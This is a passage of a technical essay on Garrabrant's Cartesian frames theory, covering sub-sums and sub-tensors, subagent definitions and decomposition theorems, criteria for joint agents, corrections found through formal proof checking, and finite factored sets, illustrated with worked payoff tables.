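| all four | Bob sees her move and can respond in any way |

The other nine subsets are the remaining four pairs, the four single columns and the empty set. For example, keeping only "Bob cooperates" and "Bob copies Alice" turns the top row into (2, 2), so Alice is certain to get 2 if she commits to cooperating. But C₁ allows for a Bob who defects against her. A modeller who knows that Bob will never do this should have removed the 0 from C₁ before forming the sum.

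Alice can ensure the same sets of payoffs in all seven tables, because each row keeps all its distinct entries. The tables differ in when each row is better. Defecting gives her a higher payoff in every column of the first and fourth tables. Each of the other five has a "Bob copies Alice" column, where cooperating gives her a higher payoff.

P ⊗ P has two columns, and two of their four subsets qualify. If we keep only column 1, moving the second player's choice back into the environment gives the first player a table with two columns, which is P. If we keep both columns, the same step gives her four columns. Three of them contain only zeros, and merging those three gives P again. The other two subsets leave out column 1, so they contain no 1s and P cannot be recovered from them.

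P ⊠ P therefore contains two teams. One can ensure that the Earth survives and the other can't.

### Why duplicates make no difference

Garrabrant proved that these counts don't depend on how finely the original columns were labelled, in the following sense. If C′ ≃ C and D′ ≃ D, then for every sub-sum of C and D, there is a biextensionally equivalent sub-sum of C′ and D′. The same is true of sub-tensors.

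To prove this for a sub-sum with columns X, we use the morphisms between C and C′, which translate each column of C into a column of C′ with matching entries, and the similar morphisms between D and D′. Each column in X is a pair (e, f), so we translate e and f separately to get a column of C′ ⊕ D′. Let X′ be the set of columns obtained this way.

Two columns in X can have the same translation only if they were duplicates, so the table with columns X′ is equivalent to the original table. It also satisfies the condition for a sub-sum. Its rows from C′ form a table equivalent to the C part of the old sub-sum, which is equivalent to C and therefore to C′. The same argument applies to the rows from D′.

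For a sub-tensor, each column is a morphism from C to D*. We translate it by adding a morphism at each end,

C′ → C → D* → D′*,

and the composite is a column of C′ ⊗ D′. The rest of the argument is the same.

For example, suppose we split "Bob cooperates" in C₁ into two columns, according to whether Bob is wearing a hat. C₁ becomes (2, 2, 0), and its sum with C₂ has six columns and 64 subsets of columns. Of these, 39 qualify as sub-sums, but merging duplicates reduces them to the same seven tables as before.

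### When no sub-tensor exists

If C and D each have at least one environment, C ⊕ D is one of its own sub-sums, because E × F includes every column of both frames. The tensor is not always one of its own sub-tensors. If Alice can ensure something that Bob can prevent, C ⊗ D has no columns, so neither original table can be recovered and C ⊠ D is empty. Q ⊠ Q₃ is also empty for the number-matching games Q and Q₃, since there is no morphism from Q to the dual of Q₃.

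A tensor can have columns and still have no sub-tensors. In the umbrella example, U represents someone who decides about her umbrella without knowing the weather, and R represents a bystander on a rainy day. R ⊗ U has a single column, for rain. Moving the bystander's only option back into the environment doesn't add any columns, so the umbrella's owner gets a table without the "sun" column of U. R ⊗ U is therefore not one of its own sub-tensors. Deleting its only column can't restore the "sun" column, so R ⊠ U is empty.

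The two tables differ on what might happen, because U allows for sunshine and R doesn't. To form a team that satisfies the definition, the modeller must first decide which table is right and change the other. This requirement is strict, since in ordinary life someone who knows it is raining can join someone who doesn't. But the definition makes the mismatch visible, whereas tensor drops the possibility of sunshine without warning.

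For finite tables, C ⊠ D is empty whenever C ⊗ D is not one of its own sub-tensors, because deleting columns can't restore a missing column.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested that sub-sums and sub-tensors should therefore take priority over sums and tensors. There is a good case for this when modelling joint agents, but sub-sums and sub-tensors are harder to calculate with. The sum is the coproduct, so morphisms from C₁ and C₂ to the same frame always combine into a single morphism from C₁ ⊕ C₂. Sub-sums can lack this property. For example, C₁ and C₂ each have a morphism to the four-column table above, but Alice's original table has none, because the backward function would have to send "Bob copies Alice" to a column containing 2 and 1, and that table has no such column.

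Another inconvenience is that ⊞ and ⊠ return sets of frames, so anyone who wants to add a third member to a team must first choose which two-member team to extend.

### One pair of tables, many teams

This choice can be wide, as the voting example shows. If worlds differ only in whether the party happens, Jack and Kate both have the same three-column frame M. M ⊗ M has six columns. The majority decides in two of them, and a single voter (Jack, Kate or Luke) decides alone in each of the other four.

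A subset of these six columns gives a sub-tensor if all three columns of M appear both when we recover Jack's table and when we recover Kate's. Of the 64 subsets, 40 meet this condition. One contains just the two majority columns and is the correct team under simple majority rule. Another contains all six and is the correct team under the coin rule. A third contains only the columns in which Jack or Kate is dictator, as if Luke had already been ruled out as dictator.

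The team controls whether the party happens only if the modeller has deleted both columns in which Luke is dictator. This is true of 7 of the 40 sub-tensors. In the other 33, Jack and Kate can't ensure a party, can't prevent one, or can do neither. Their individual tables are the same in all 40.

A table for the team determines a table for each member, since we can always move the other member's choice back into the environment. But the members' tables don't determine the team's table. Similarly, the joint distribution of two coin tosses determines the odds for each coin, but two fair coins could land independently or always match.

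The modeller must therefore specify how the agents fit into each other's environments, because the members' tables leave this out. For each state of the world outside the team, she has to say which environment Alice faces for each of Bob's choices, and which Bob faces for each of Alice's. She has to propose the joint agent herself, but she can use the conditions on sub-tensors to check it against its members' tables.

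## Subagents and the test for membership in a joint agent

Given one frame for a team and another for a person, we can ask whether the person belongs to the team. Garrabrant tests this with a relation between frames, written C ◃ D and read "C is a subagent of D". He wanted the relation to cover two cases that look quite different: a football player is a subagent of his team, and a driver who has promised to avoid the country road is a subagent of the driver she was before the promise. He claims that we should think of these primarily as one concept, partly because the definition is simple.

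### Three definitions

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). The covering definition is the easiest to check on a table. Under this definition, C ◃ D if, for every column e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e.

Each morphism is one way for C's agent to act through D's agent. Together, the morphisms must cover every environment that C's agent might face. In the election with Jack, Kate and Luke, there are two morphisms from Jack's frame J₃ to JK, the frame of Jack and Kate, one for each way Kate can vote. The morphism in which she votes yes sends Luke's two votes back to the two columns of J₃ where she votes yes, and the other sends them back to the two columns where she votes no. Together they cover all four columns, so Jack is a subagent of the team. Luke isn't, because there is no morphism from his frame L₃ to JK.

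Different columns of C may need different morphisms. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the condition as equivalent to having a single morphism whose backward function reaches every column of C, but requiring a single morphism is too strong. If only two players have buttons, their team has one column, so any morphism from the button frame P to the team reaches only one of P's two columns, and reaching both takes two morphisms.

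Under the categorical definition, C ◃ D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥. This agrees with the covering definition because each morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to one column of C. If a morphism from D to ⊥ corresponds to column f of D, its composite with (g, h) corresponds to column h(f) of C.

This version is convenient for general proofs, such as the proof that ◃ is transitive. Suppose C ◃ D and D ◃ X. Any morphism from C to ⊥ passes through D, and the part from D to ⊥ passes through X, so the whole morphism passes through X and C ◃ X. In the corporation example, a personal assistant who is a subagent of the sales department must also be a subagent of the corporation, but need not be a subagent of the finance department.

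The third definition best explains what the relation means. Let G = (X, Y, ⋄) be a frame whose entries are options of D instead of worlds. G describes a game that determines what D's agent does. Garrabrant writes D°(G) for the frame with rows X, columns Y × F, and entries

(x ⋄ y) ⋆ f.

C ◃ D if C ≃ D°(G) for some G. This is the currying definition, named after the logician's trick of turning a function of two inputs into a function that returns functions. For Jack and his team with Kate, G is

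| G | Kate votes y | Kate votes n |
|---|---|---|
| Jack votes y | both vote y | only Jack votes y |
| Jack votes n | only Kate votes y | both vote n |

JK has two columns, for Luke's two votes. Combining them with Kate's two votes gives Jack the four columns of J₃.

For a football player, the rows of G are what he can do, its columns are what his team-mates can do, and its entries are what the team does as a result. The team's environment, F, includes the rival team and the referee. The player's environment is Y × F, which consists of his team-mates together with everything the team faces.

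To get from the covering definition to this one, let G have the same rows as C and one column for each morphism (g, h) from C to D, with entry g(a) in row a. Then D°(G) has a column for each choice of (g, h) and a column f of D, with entry g(a) ⋆ f in row a. This entry equals a · h(f), so the column is a copy of column h(f) of C. By the covering condition, every column of C is copied at least once, so D°(G) and C differ only in duplicate columns.

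In the other direction, each column y of G gives a morphism from D°(G) to D that sends x to x ⋄ y and f to (y, f). These morphisms reach every column of D°(G). The same holds for any frame equivalent to D°(G), because replacing a column with its duplicate in a backward function doesn't affect the matching condition.

### Stricter than a morphism

There are morphisms in both directions between the button frame P and the doomed frame, whose only entry is 0, but the subagent relation holds in only one direction. The doomed agent is a subagent of P because a player who commits to pressing becomes the doomed agent. P is not a subagent of the doomed frame because no morphism from P to the doomed frame reaches the column "other refrains", where the player's choice matters.

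If C has at least one column, C ◃ D requires at least one morphism from C to D, so D's agent can ensure whatever C's agent can. If C has no columns, the condition holds automatically. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* therefore lists ⊤ ◃ C for every frame C. It also lists C ◃ ⊥, which makes every agent a subagent of the agent that controls everything. The first result is awkward for a test of membership because the tensor of Jack's frame with itself collapses to ⊤, so an impossible team of two Jacks counts as a subagent of any agent.

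### Commitments and teams

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized Garrabrant's series in his Alignment Newsletter. He left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it unintuitive, and explained its two special cases separately.

The first case is the additive subagent, written C ◃₊ D, which has fewer options but faces the same environment. Formally, there are sets X ⊆ Y and Z and a function f from Y × Z to W such that, up to duplicates,

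C has rows X and columns Z,

D has rows Y and columns Z,

and both tables take their entries from f. The driver who knows only the seaside road and the highway is an additive subagent of the driver who also knows the country road.

The second case is the multiplicative subagent, written C ◃ₓ D, which has a share in every option. There are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that, up to duplicates,

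C has rows X and columns Y × Z,

D has rows X × Y and columns Z,

and the entries of both tables are f(x, y, z). For a team, X is what one member can do, Y is what the others can do, and Z is everything outside the team. The only difference between the two tables is whether Y belongs to the agent or the environment.

The names come from sums and tensors. C ◃₊ D holds if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame C′, and C ◃ₓ D holds if D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some C′. Garrabrant calls C′ a brother of C for a sub-sum and a sister for a sub-tensor. If someone has committed to carrying an umbrella, her brother is the version of her that committed to leaving it at home. A football player's sister can be the rest of his team.

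The two kinds of definition agree. In the additive case, the brother has the rows of Y that are not in X. Its sum with C has a column for every pair of elements of Z, and deleting every column except those of the form (z, z) leaves D. In the multiplicative case, the sister has rows Y and columns X × Z. Each z gives a column of the tensor of C and the sister, in which C's agent faces (y, z) when the sister chooses y, and the sister faces (x, z) when C's agent chooses x. Keeping only these columns gives D.

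We can also tell the two kinds apart by the game G. For an additive subagent, G needs only one column, because nobody else influences what D does. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of D must appear somewhere in G, because the team hasn't given up any options.

### The decomposition theorems

The first decomposition theorem makes these two cases the building blocks of the general relation: C ◃ D exactly when there is a frame M such that

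C ◃ₓ M ◃₊ D.

To prove this, suppose C ◃ D, so that C ≃ D°(G) for some frame G over D's options. Let B′ be the set of D's options that appear as entries in G, and let M be D restricted to the rows in B′. M has some of D's rows and all of its columns, so M ◃₊ D.

Computing D°(G) never requires a row outside B′, so D°(G) is the same frame as M°(G). We can write M with one row for each pair (x, y), which stands for the option x ⋄ y. Every option of M appears in G, so this lists all of M's rows, perhaps with repetitions. M is therefore equivalent to a frame with rows X × Y and columns F, and C is equivalent to the frame with rows X and columns Y × F, so C ◃ₓ M by definition.

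Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and ◃ is transitive, so C ◃ₓ M ◃₊ D implies C ◃ D.

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. When the group commits to football, it loses its baseball options. Alice the football player is a member of this committed group. Her frame differs from that of Alice the baseball player, who would have had other options and other things to respond to.

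By the second decomposition theorem, there is a morphism from C to D exactly when there is a frame M such that M ◃₊ D and M* ◃₊ C*. This restates the earlier observation that every morphism first removes columns and then adds rows, where M is the frame with C's rows and D's columns. Together, the theorems explain why a morphism is a poor test of membership. A morphism can remove columns from the environment, as when the other player promises to press the button, and learning such a fact doesn't make anyone part of a larger agent.

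### Four operations on a single frame

Garrabrant also defines operations that start with one frame and redraw its boundary. Shah explains several of them with Alice's dinner. She can cook or eat out, and then has to pick a recipe or a restaurant. In a smaller version, Alice can cook soup, cook curry or go out for pizza, and Bob joins her if he is free:

| Alice | Bob is busy | Bob is free |
|---|---|---|
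| cook soup | soup for one | soup for two |
| cook curry | curry for one | curry for two |
| go out | pizza for one | pizza for two |

**Committing** deletes rows. If Alice commits to cooking, her frame becomes

| | Bob is busy | Bob is free |
|---|---|---|
| cook soup | soup for one | soup for two |
| cook curry | curry for one | curry for two |

The result is an additive subagent of Alice.

**Assuming** deletes columns. If Alice assumes that Bob is free, her frame becomes

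| | Bob is free |
|---|---|
| cook soup | soup for two |
| cook curry | curry for two |
| go out | pizza for two |

Neither this agent nor the original Alice is a subagent of the other, although there is a morphism from the original frame to the new one. Assuming is useful when a remote possibility takes away an agent's control. The umbrella's owner controls nothing if a meteor might strike before she is born, but she regains control of her umbrella if we assume that it won't.

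Assuming and committing can both be described in linear logic. Let 1_S again be the bystander who knows that the world will be in S. Assuming S gives a frame isomorphic to 1_S ⊗ C, so it amounts to teaming up with a powerless agent who has been promised S. The team R ⊗ U, made up of a bystander on a rainy day and an umbrella's owner, was an example. Committing to S, by keeping only the rows that lie inside S, gives 1_S ⊸ C, which Garrabrant admits is less intuitive. This frame is C with a hole that 1_S would fill, and only options that guarantee S can have such a hole.

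**Externalizing** moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. The modeller divides the options into groups, here {soup, curry} and {pizza}. A row of the new frame picks one option from each group, in case that group comes up, while the environment picks the group. Someone else now decides whether Alice cooks:

| | cook, Bob busy | cook, Bob free | go out, Bob busy | go out, Bob free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
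| soup if cooking | soup for one | soup for two | pizza for one | pizza for two |
| curry if cooking | curry for one | curry for two | pizza for one | pizza for two |

This part of Alice, which carries out a plan, is a multiplicative subagent of her. Its sister decides only whether to cook, and has the recipe in its environment. Together, they have all of Alice's original options, so a single person can also be a joint agent. Alice after her first move in a chess game is another multiplicative subagent, which we get by externalizing that move.

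**Internalizing** does the same to the columns. The modeller divides the environment's columns into groups and lets the agent pick the group. If we internalize whether Bob is free, the agent has six rows and one column:

| | outcome |
|---|---|
| cook soup, Bob busy | soup for one |
| cook soup, Bob free | soup for two |
| cook curry, Bob busy | curry for one |
| cook curry, Bob free | curry for two |
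| go out, Bob busy | pizza for one |
| go out, Bob free | pizza for two |

Alice is a multiplicative subagent of this larger agent, which controls Bob's evening as well as her own.

Internalizing and externalizing are not inverses in general. If we externalize whether Bob is free, the new agent picks one dinner for when he is busy and another for when he is free. It has 3 × 3 = 9 rows, compared with Alice's three. The six extra rows are plans that Alice can't carry out, because they depend on whether Bob is free and she has to decide without knowing. As Shah notes, the agent can observe a fact exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it gives back the original frame, apart from duplicates.

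### When each agent is part of the other

Garrabrant found that ◃ can hold in both directions between two different agents, even after merging duplicates. This differs from the usual relation between part and whole, in which a hand is part of a body but the body isn't part of the hand.

In his example, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob:

| Alice | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
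|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
| let Bob decide | cake | pie |

Alice and Bob as a team have a single column, and their options reduce to cake and pie. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team, since Bob is the only thing in her environment. If she commits to deciding for herself, the third row of her table disappears and its two columns become duplicates. Merging them gives the team's table, so the team is also an additive subagent of Alice.

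The frames are not equivalent, because Alice's has three different rows and two different columns. Yet each agent is a subagent of the other, since both can ensure cake and both can ensure pie. The extra row lets Alice hand over a choice that she can already make herself. Garrabrant compares this to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player lets a random device choose between two moves, with Bob acting like a coin that the environment can't see.

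Garrabrant conjectured informally that finite frames are mutual subagents only if we can get from one to the other by adding and deleting rows of this sort. Infinite frames can behave differently. In one he describes, giving up an option produces a different table, and giving up another restores the original pattern. The original table and the different one are then mutual subagents, with no delegation involved.

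The cake example shows that ◃ doesn't always distinguish a team from a leader who could decide everything alone. The two halves of the relation still relate the tables differently. Under one half, Alice is a member of the team, while under the other, the team's table is what remains of Alice's after a commitment.

### A comparison with ordinary subobjects

An experienced category theorist who read Garrabrant's work pointed out that his definition differs from the standard notion of a subobject and asked how he thought the two compared. A subset comes with a one-to-one inclusion function, but arrows in a category need not be functions, so "one-to-one" may have no meaning. *A general theory of sub things* (Cook, 2022) explains that the usual substitute is a monomorphism, an arrow m such that m ∘ u = m ∘ v only if u = v. A subobject of B is then an object A together with a monomorphism from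 A to B.

By the reader's calculation, a morphism (g, h) of frames is a monomorphism when g is one-to-one and h reaches every column. A single monomorphism from C is enough to cover C, so a subobject is always a subagent. The converse fails for ⊤, which is a subagent of every frame but has no morphism to most of them.

The standard notion of subobject also fails for teams. Jack's frame has four different columns and his team with Kate has two, so no single backward function can reach all of Jack's. He is therefore a subagent of the team but not a subobject. A subobject has some of the larger agent's options and may be unable to distinguish some of the larger agent's environments. This suits commitments well, but a theory of joint agents needs a relation that holds between each team-mate and the team.

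### A criterion that every coalition meets

A frame D is a joint agent with given members if its rows are combinations of the members' options and if, for each member, moving the other members' options into the environment gives that member's own frame, apart from duplicates. For two members, this means D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of their frames. Each member is then a multiplicative subagent of D.

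The criterion rejects a team whose table leaves out an environment that a member's table includes, and it rejects Luke as a member of JK. But the result depends on how much detail the worlds include. If they specify only whether the party takes place, then under majority rule all three voters have the same frame, M. Because M is Jack's frame, it is a multiplicative subagent of the coarse frame of Jack and Kate's team. M is also Luke's frame, so the criterion now accepts Luke as a member of the team, even though he is not in it.

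Detailed worlds remove this error, but the test has a more basic limitation, which is that every member of every coalition passes it. Suppose n players each choose an option, and every combination of choices leads to a world. For any coalition and any member of it, let X be that member's options, Y the combined options of the rest of the coalition, and Z the combined options of everyone outside it. The coalition's frame has rows X × Y and columns Z, the member's frame has rows X and columns Y × Z, and both take their entries from the same function. The member's frame is therefore, by definition, a multiplicative subagent of the coalition's frame.

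Every coalition therefore passes the test, including all 7 nonempty coalitions of three voters and all 1,048,575 of twenty voters. Two opponents in a chess match are a joint agent, and so are a baker in Lisbon and a bus driver in Osaka who have never heard of each other. The criterion depends only on what combinations of options would lead to, not on the members' goals, their beliefs about one another or their means of coordinating.

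The members of a joint agent need not be agents in the ordinary sense. In Shah's deliberately unnatural example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does, and cool if neither does. By the criterion, the atmosphere and the ice sheets form a joint agent that controls the climate.

This objection would be decisive against a method for detecting agents, but Garrabrant starts by assuming that the agent of a frame can choose freely among its rows, and then studies what follows from drawing the boundary in one place or another. Shah warns readers not to expect the theory to locate agents inside a neural network. On his account, a frame is appropriate *if* the modeller already treats part of the world as able to make choices.

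For that purpose, a permissive criterion has some value, because it lets us ask what a coalition could achieve before we know whether it will ever act together. Under majority rule with three voters, four of the seven coalitions control whether the party takes place, namely the three pairs and the full group. If we recognized only coalitions with a shared plan, we couldn't ask what two voters who hadn't yet met could achieve, even though the answer might give them a reason to meet.

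The objection is stronger against Garrabrant and colleagues' proposal to judge groups and their members by the same standard of rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although their joint frame has a row in which both cooperate and get 2 each. A single agent who cared about both payoffs would be irrational to choose mutual defection, so the rational players seem to form an irrational group.

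However, the same reasoning would count any two prisoners as irrational, including two who can't communicate or bind each other to a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Alice can cooperate if she pleases, and so can Bob, but nobody can make it true that *both* cooperate. The pair counts as irrational only because the joint frame assumes a power of choice that the pair doesn't have.

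Before we apply a common standard of rationality to a group, we therefore need a reason to treat it as one chooser, such as a manager the members obey, a contract they can enforce, or a voting procedure that binds them. A corporation often has all three. For such a group, the 2021 paper's further questions make sense, including whether the members' values match the group's and which members it matters most to keep aligned. Answering them requires preferences and probabilities, which the tables don't yet contain, and outside evidence that the group can carry out its decisions.

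## Machine-checked proofs and other models of joint agents, 2021 to 2026

The theory of joint agents depends on many short proofs, and several proofs in Garrabrant's series consist of the single word "Trivial". Readers who checked the series line by line found that some of its claims were false as stated.

A proof assistant is a program that does this kind of checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so an author can't skip a case because it looks easy. Results from the series have a formal version in HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. The checker could itself be wrong, so in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved that the core rules of HOL Light, one of the HOL provers, are sound, including its rules for introducing definitions. They also produced a working version of the core and proved that it follows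 those rules. Ramana Kumar, the lead author, is the reader who found Garrabrant's mistake about sums.

### The mistake about sums

The example of the two envoys showed that Garrabrant was wrong to claim that a sum controls only what one of its parts controls. Kumar's own counterexample uses two tables over the worlds x and y. C has the rows (y, x) and (x, x), and D has the rows (x, y) and (y, y).

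If x means that the Earth is destroyed and y means that it is saved, C is the button frame, and D is a game in which each player has a button that saves the Earth. A player of C can ensure x but not y, and a player of D can ensure y but not x, so neither controls the Earth's fate. Someone who can choose which game to join does control it, because they can ensure either outcome.

Garrabrant deleted the claim and remarked, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." Early versions of his theory dealt only with what agents can ensure, and for ensuring, the claim holds except for null, the frame with no rows and no columns. If C has one row and one column, C ⊕ null has one row and no columns, so its agent counts as ensuring everything, even impossibilities. Garrabrant advises against thinking of null as a real frame, but in a proof assistant the theorem must exclude null explicitly.

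### An observer as a team

Most of the other corrections concern observing. Garrabrant eventually gave eight definitions of what it means for an agent to observe something and proved them equivalent. One of them treats the observer as a joint agent.

Consider again the person who looks out of the window before deciding about her umbrella. We can split her into a rainy self, who decides what to do if it rains, and a sunny self, who decides what to do if the sun shines. Each is powerless in the other's weather:

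| Rainy self | rain | sun, umbrella carried | sun, umbrella left |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us | ns |
| leave | nr | us | ns |

| Sunny self | sun | rain, umbrella carried | rain, umbrella left |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | us | ur | nr |
| leave | ns | ur | nr |

Two of the 81 pairs of functions that could be columns of their tensor satisfy the matching condition. In one, it rains, and the sunny self's environment records whatever the rainy self does. In the other, the sun shines and the roles are reversed. The tensor therefore has four rows and two columns, and it is exactly the four-policy table for the person at the window.

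An agent is powerless outside S if, in any column where one of its options leads to a world outside S, all its options lead to that same world. An agent can observe whether S holds if its frame is equivalent to the tensor of two frames, one powerless outside S and the other powerless inside it. The two teammates don't need to tell each other what they have seen, because one can affect the outcome only when S holds and the other only when it doesn't.

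The original proof that this definition agrees with the others had several gaps, one of which again involved null. By the definition that uses products, null can observe everything. Garrabrant's method for splitting null into a team gives null ⊗ null, which has no rows and one column, made of two empty functions. This is the frame 0, so the two definitions disagree until a special clause covers agents with no options.

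In another step, two frames were called isomorphic when they were only biextensionally equivalent. For example, splitting the window table by weather gives two tables with four rows each, and their product has 16 rows, but only four of them are distinct. In a third step, two columns were treated as one because their entries agreed, which can be fixed by merging duplicates at the start. These repairs did not change the theory of ordinary agents. The mistake about sums was more serious because it implied that anyone who chooses between representatives lacks a power they actually have.

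### What the 2021 paper left open

Herrmann and Lopez-Wild rewrote the theory for philosophers, as Garrabrant (2021) explained when he announced their paper. The main text covers tables, morphisms, coarser worlds and subagents. It omits sum, product and tensor, so readers can build a larger agent only by internalizing, which moves part of the environment into the agent.

On the three voters, internalizing doesn't quite recover the team. Suppose we start from Jack's table and internalize Kate's vote. By the paper's definition, the new environment must pick one column of Jack's table for each way Kate might vote, and this gives it four choices:

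| | Luke n | Luke y | Luke copies Kate | Luke does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both vote y | yyn | yyy | yyy | yyn |
| only Jack votes y | ynn | yny | ynn | yny |
| only Kate votes y | nyn | nyy | nyy | nyn |
| both vote n | nnn | nny | nnn | nny |

If Luke can't see Kate's vote, the last two columns are spurious, like the columns where Bob reacts to Alice in the prisoner's dilemma. The team can still ensure the same things, because each row contains the same two worlds as before. But even with all eight worlds spelled out, this way of building the joint agent requires a modeller to delete columns, whereas tensor gives the right table directly.

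Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D's environment is a multiplicative subagent of C's environment. For example, Jack belongs to the team of Jack and Kate, and that team's environment, Luke, belongs to Jack's environment, which is Kate and Luke.

Among the questions left for later, probability is probably the most pressing, since without it nobody can say that an agent maximizes expected utility. It is easy to put probabilities on the columns of one table, but harder to combine them when agents form a team. Suppose Jack is sure that Kate and Luke will vote alike, and thinks yes and no equally likely. He then teams up with Kate, and they consider a plan in which he votes yes and she votes no. Under majority rule, Luke's vote then decides whether there is a party. Jack's probability that Luke votes yes was one half, but his probability that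 Luke votes yes given that Kate votes no was zero. The team should use zero if Luke copies Kate, and one half if both just read the same newspaper, but Jack's probabilities over his columns don't distinguish these cases. Kate may also have different beliefs about Luke, in which case somebody has to decide whose beliefs the team adopts.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be simpler, since one can replace each world with a number, as in their snack example. But the order of steps matters for joint agents. Suppose Jack gets 1 if the party happens and 0 if it doesn't, while Kate gets the reverse. If we write these payoffs into their separate tables and then take the tensor, the matching condition compares Jack's payoff with Kate's. The result has six columns, and every outcome in them gives Jack and Kate the same payoff, which never happens in the actual election. The modeller has to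 take the tensor first, while the entries are still worlds, and put in the payoffs afterwards.

The paper also asks whether some set of subagents has good closure properties, meaning that combining its members never leads outside the set. The example of the three voters gives a partial answer. With all votes recorded, there are eight coalitions, counting the bystander as the empty one, and each has a frame. The transpose of each frame is also one of the eight, and so is the tensor of two coalitions with no member in common. But if the coalitions share a member, their tensor is ⊤, which isn't one of the eight, and sums also lead outside the set. It remains open whether a larger family has better closure properties and how useful the link with linear logic is in practice.

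Frames are also awkward for representing someone who is unsure of a mathematical fact, such as a digit of π that she hasn't worked out. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, most of which will never be actual, but worlds with the wrong digit aren't even possible. Garrabrant regarded extending frames to this kind of uncertainty as a major open problem.

### One axis for each agent

A table has only two sides, so a third party has to go on one of them. An obvious alternative is an array with a separate axis for each agent, which one extension of the theory calls a Cartesian object.

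For the three voters, this is a 2 × 2 × 2 array with one world in each cell. To get Jack's table, we keep his axis as the rows and combine the other two into columns. For the team of Jack and Kate, we combine their axes into rows and leave Luke's as the columns, so the team has two columns, one for each position on Luke's axis. This construction works even if every cell records only whether the party happens, a case where the tensor of the two members' tables fails.

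The coin rule needs a fourth axis with four positions: majority rule, or Jack, Kate or Luke as dictator. The team's table then has 2 × 4 = 8 columns. Luke's vote makes no difference when Jack or Kate is dictator, so merging duplicate columns leaves the six columns of M ⊗ M. Arrays therefore give the right team under both rules, but only because the modeller draws a different array for each.

Frames already contain this idea. The definition of a multiplicative subagent uses a three-axis array, which is a function of three inputs (the member, the rest of the team and everything else). But Garrabrant chooses new axes for each comparison, while a Cartesian object fixes them once. Fixed axes amount to a fixed list of players, which he had objected to in game theory. We would need a new array if we later wanted to split the umbrella's owner into her rainy and sunny selves.

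Cartesian objects also have a weaker notion of control, called manageability, that allows for uncertainty about the other agents. Roughly, an agent manages S if one of its actions makes S happen with probability at least θ, or makes S fail with probability at least θ. This definition is too broad. If Kate and Luke each vote yes independently with probability 0.99, the party has a 98 per cent chance of happening even if Jack votes against it. With θ at 0.95, Jack counts as managing the party, though his vote hardly matters. A definition closer to control would require one action that makes S likely and another that makes it unlikely.

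### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory began with the set of worlds, and its definition did not include agents. He explained it in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

A partition divides a set into nonempty parts that don't overlap, and can represent a question, with one part for each answer. A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of the set. Each factor must have more than one part. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

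The eight worlds of the election have a natural factorization with three factors, one for each person's vote. The answers yes, no and yes pick out the single world yny. To form the team of Jack and Kate, we merge their two factors into one partition with four parts. Together with Luke's factor, this is again a factorization, because 4 × 2 = 8 and every combination picks out one world. No spurious environments can appear, because we never rebuild the team from separate tables. Whether the party happens is another partition of the same eight worlds, so asking a coarse question doesn't lose the details.

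The same worlds have other factorizations. We can replace the question "How does Kate vote?" with "Do Jack and Kate agree?", and the three answers still determine every world. We then work out Kate's vote from Jack's vote and whether the two agree. The AXRP interview has a similar example with strings of bits, where Garrabrant describes a factorization as a choice of which variables are primitive.

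The choice of factorization affects the order of events. In Garrabrant's theory, partition X comes no later than partition Y if every factor needed to determine X is also needed to determine Y. With the natural factorization, Jack's vote comes before the party decision, which depends on all three votes, but neither Jack's vote nor Kate's comes before the other. With the alternative factorization, Jack's vote comes before Kate's. This factorization suits an election in which Kate sees how Jack voted and then decides whether to vote the same way.

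Frames also account for time, but in terms of agents. In a game of chess, each of Alice's options is a complete strategy. At the start she can't observe, in the technical sense, Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we externalize her first move, the Alice who remains can observe Bob's. Repeating this throughout the game gives a series of subagents, each of which controls less and can observe more than the one before.

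According to AXRP, Garrabrant turned to factored sets because of a difficulty with Pearl's causal diagrams, which can't contain loops. Suppose a Go player imagines the result of a move, plays it, then sees the result. If we treat her mental picture as a simplified copy of the real outcome and draw an arrow from the outcome to the picture, we get a loop in which the outcome shapes the picture, the picture leads to the move, and the move causes the outcome. Garrabrant avoids the loop by saying that a coarse description of an event comes no later than a detailed one. The player's rough picture can then come before her move, and the detailed outcome after it.

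A factored set is in some ways more restrictive than a frame. A finite frame is a factorization with two factors, one for the agent and one for the environment, if it has at least two rows and two columns and each world appears in exactly one cell. Jack's table in the three-voter election meets these conditions. The button frame doesn't, because three of its four cells contain the same world. A set with three worlds, such as Shah's hot, neutral and cool climates, can't have two factors, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 3. The modeller has to go back to the four underlying combinations of atmosphere and ice.

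A factorization also doesn't identify any factor as somebody's choice. In settings with statistical data, Garrabrant thinks of the factors mainly as independent sources of randomness. Treating Jack's and Kate's factors as a team is our own interpretation.

### Coalitions whose members get in each other's way

Logicians who study coalitions also fix the agents in advance, but they are more flexible about overlap. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) defines a joint action of a coalition as a function that assigns an action to each member. Jack and Kate have four joint actions. The empty coalition has exactly one, which matches the bystander's single row.

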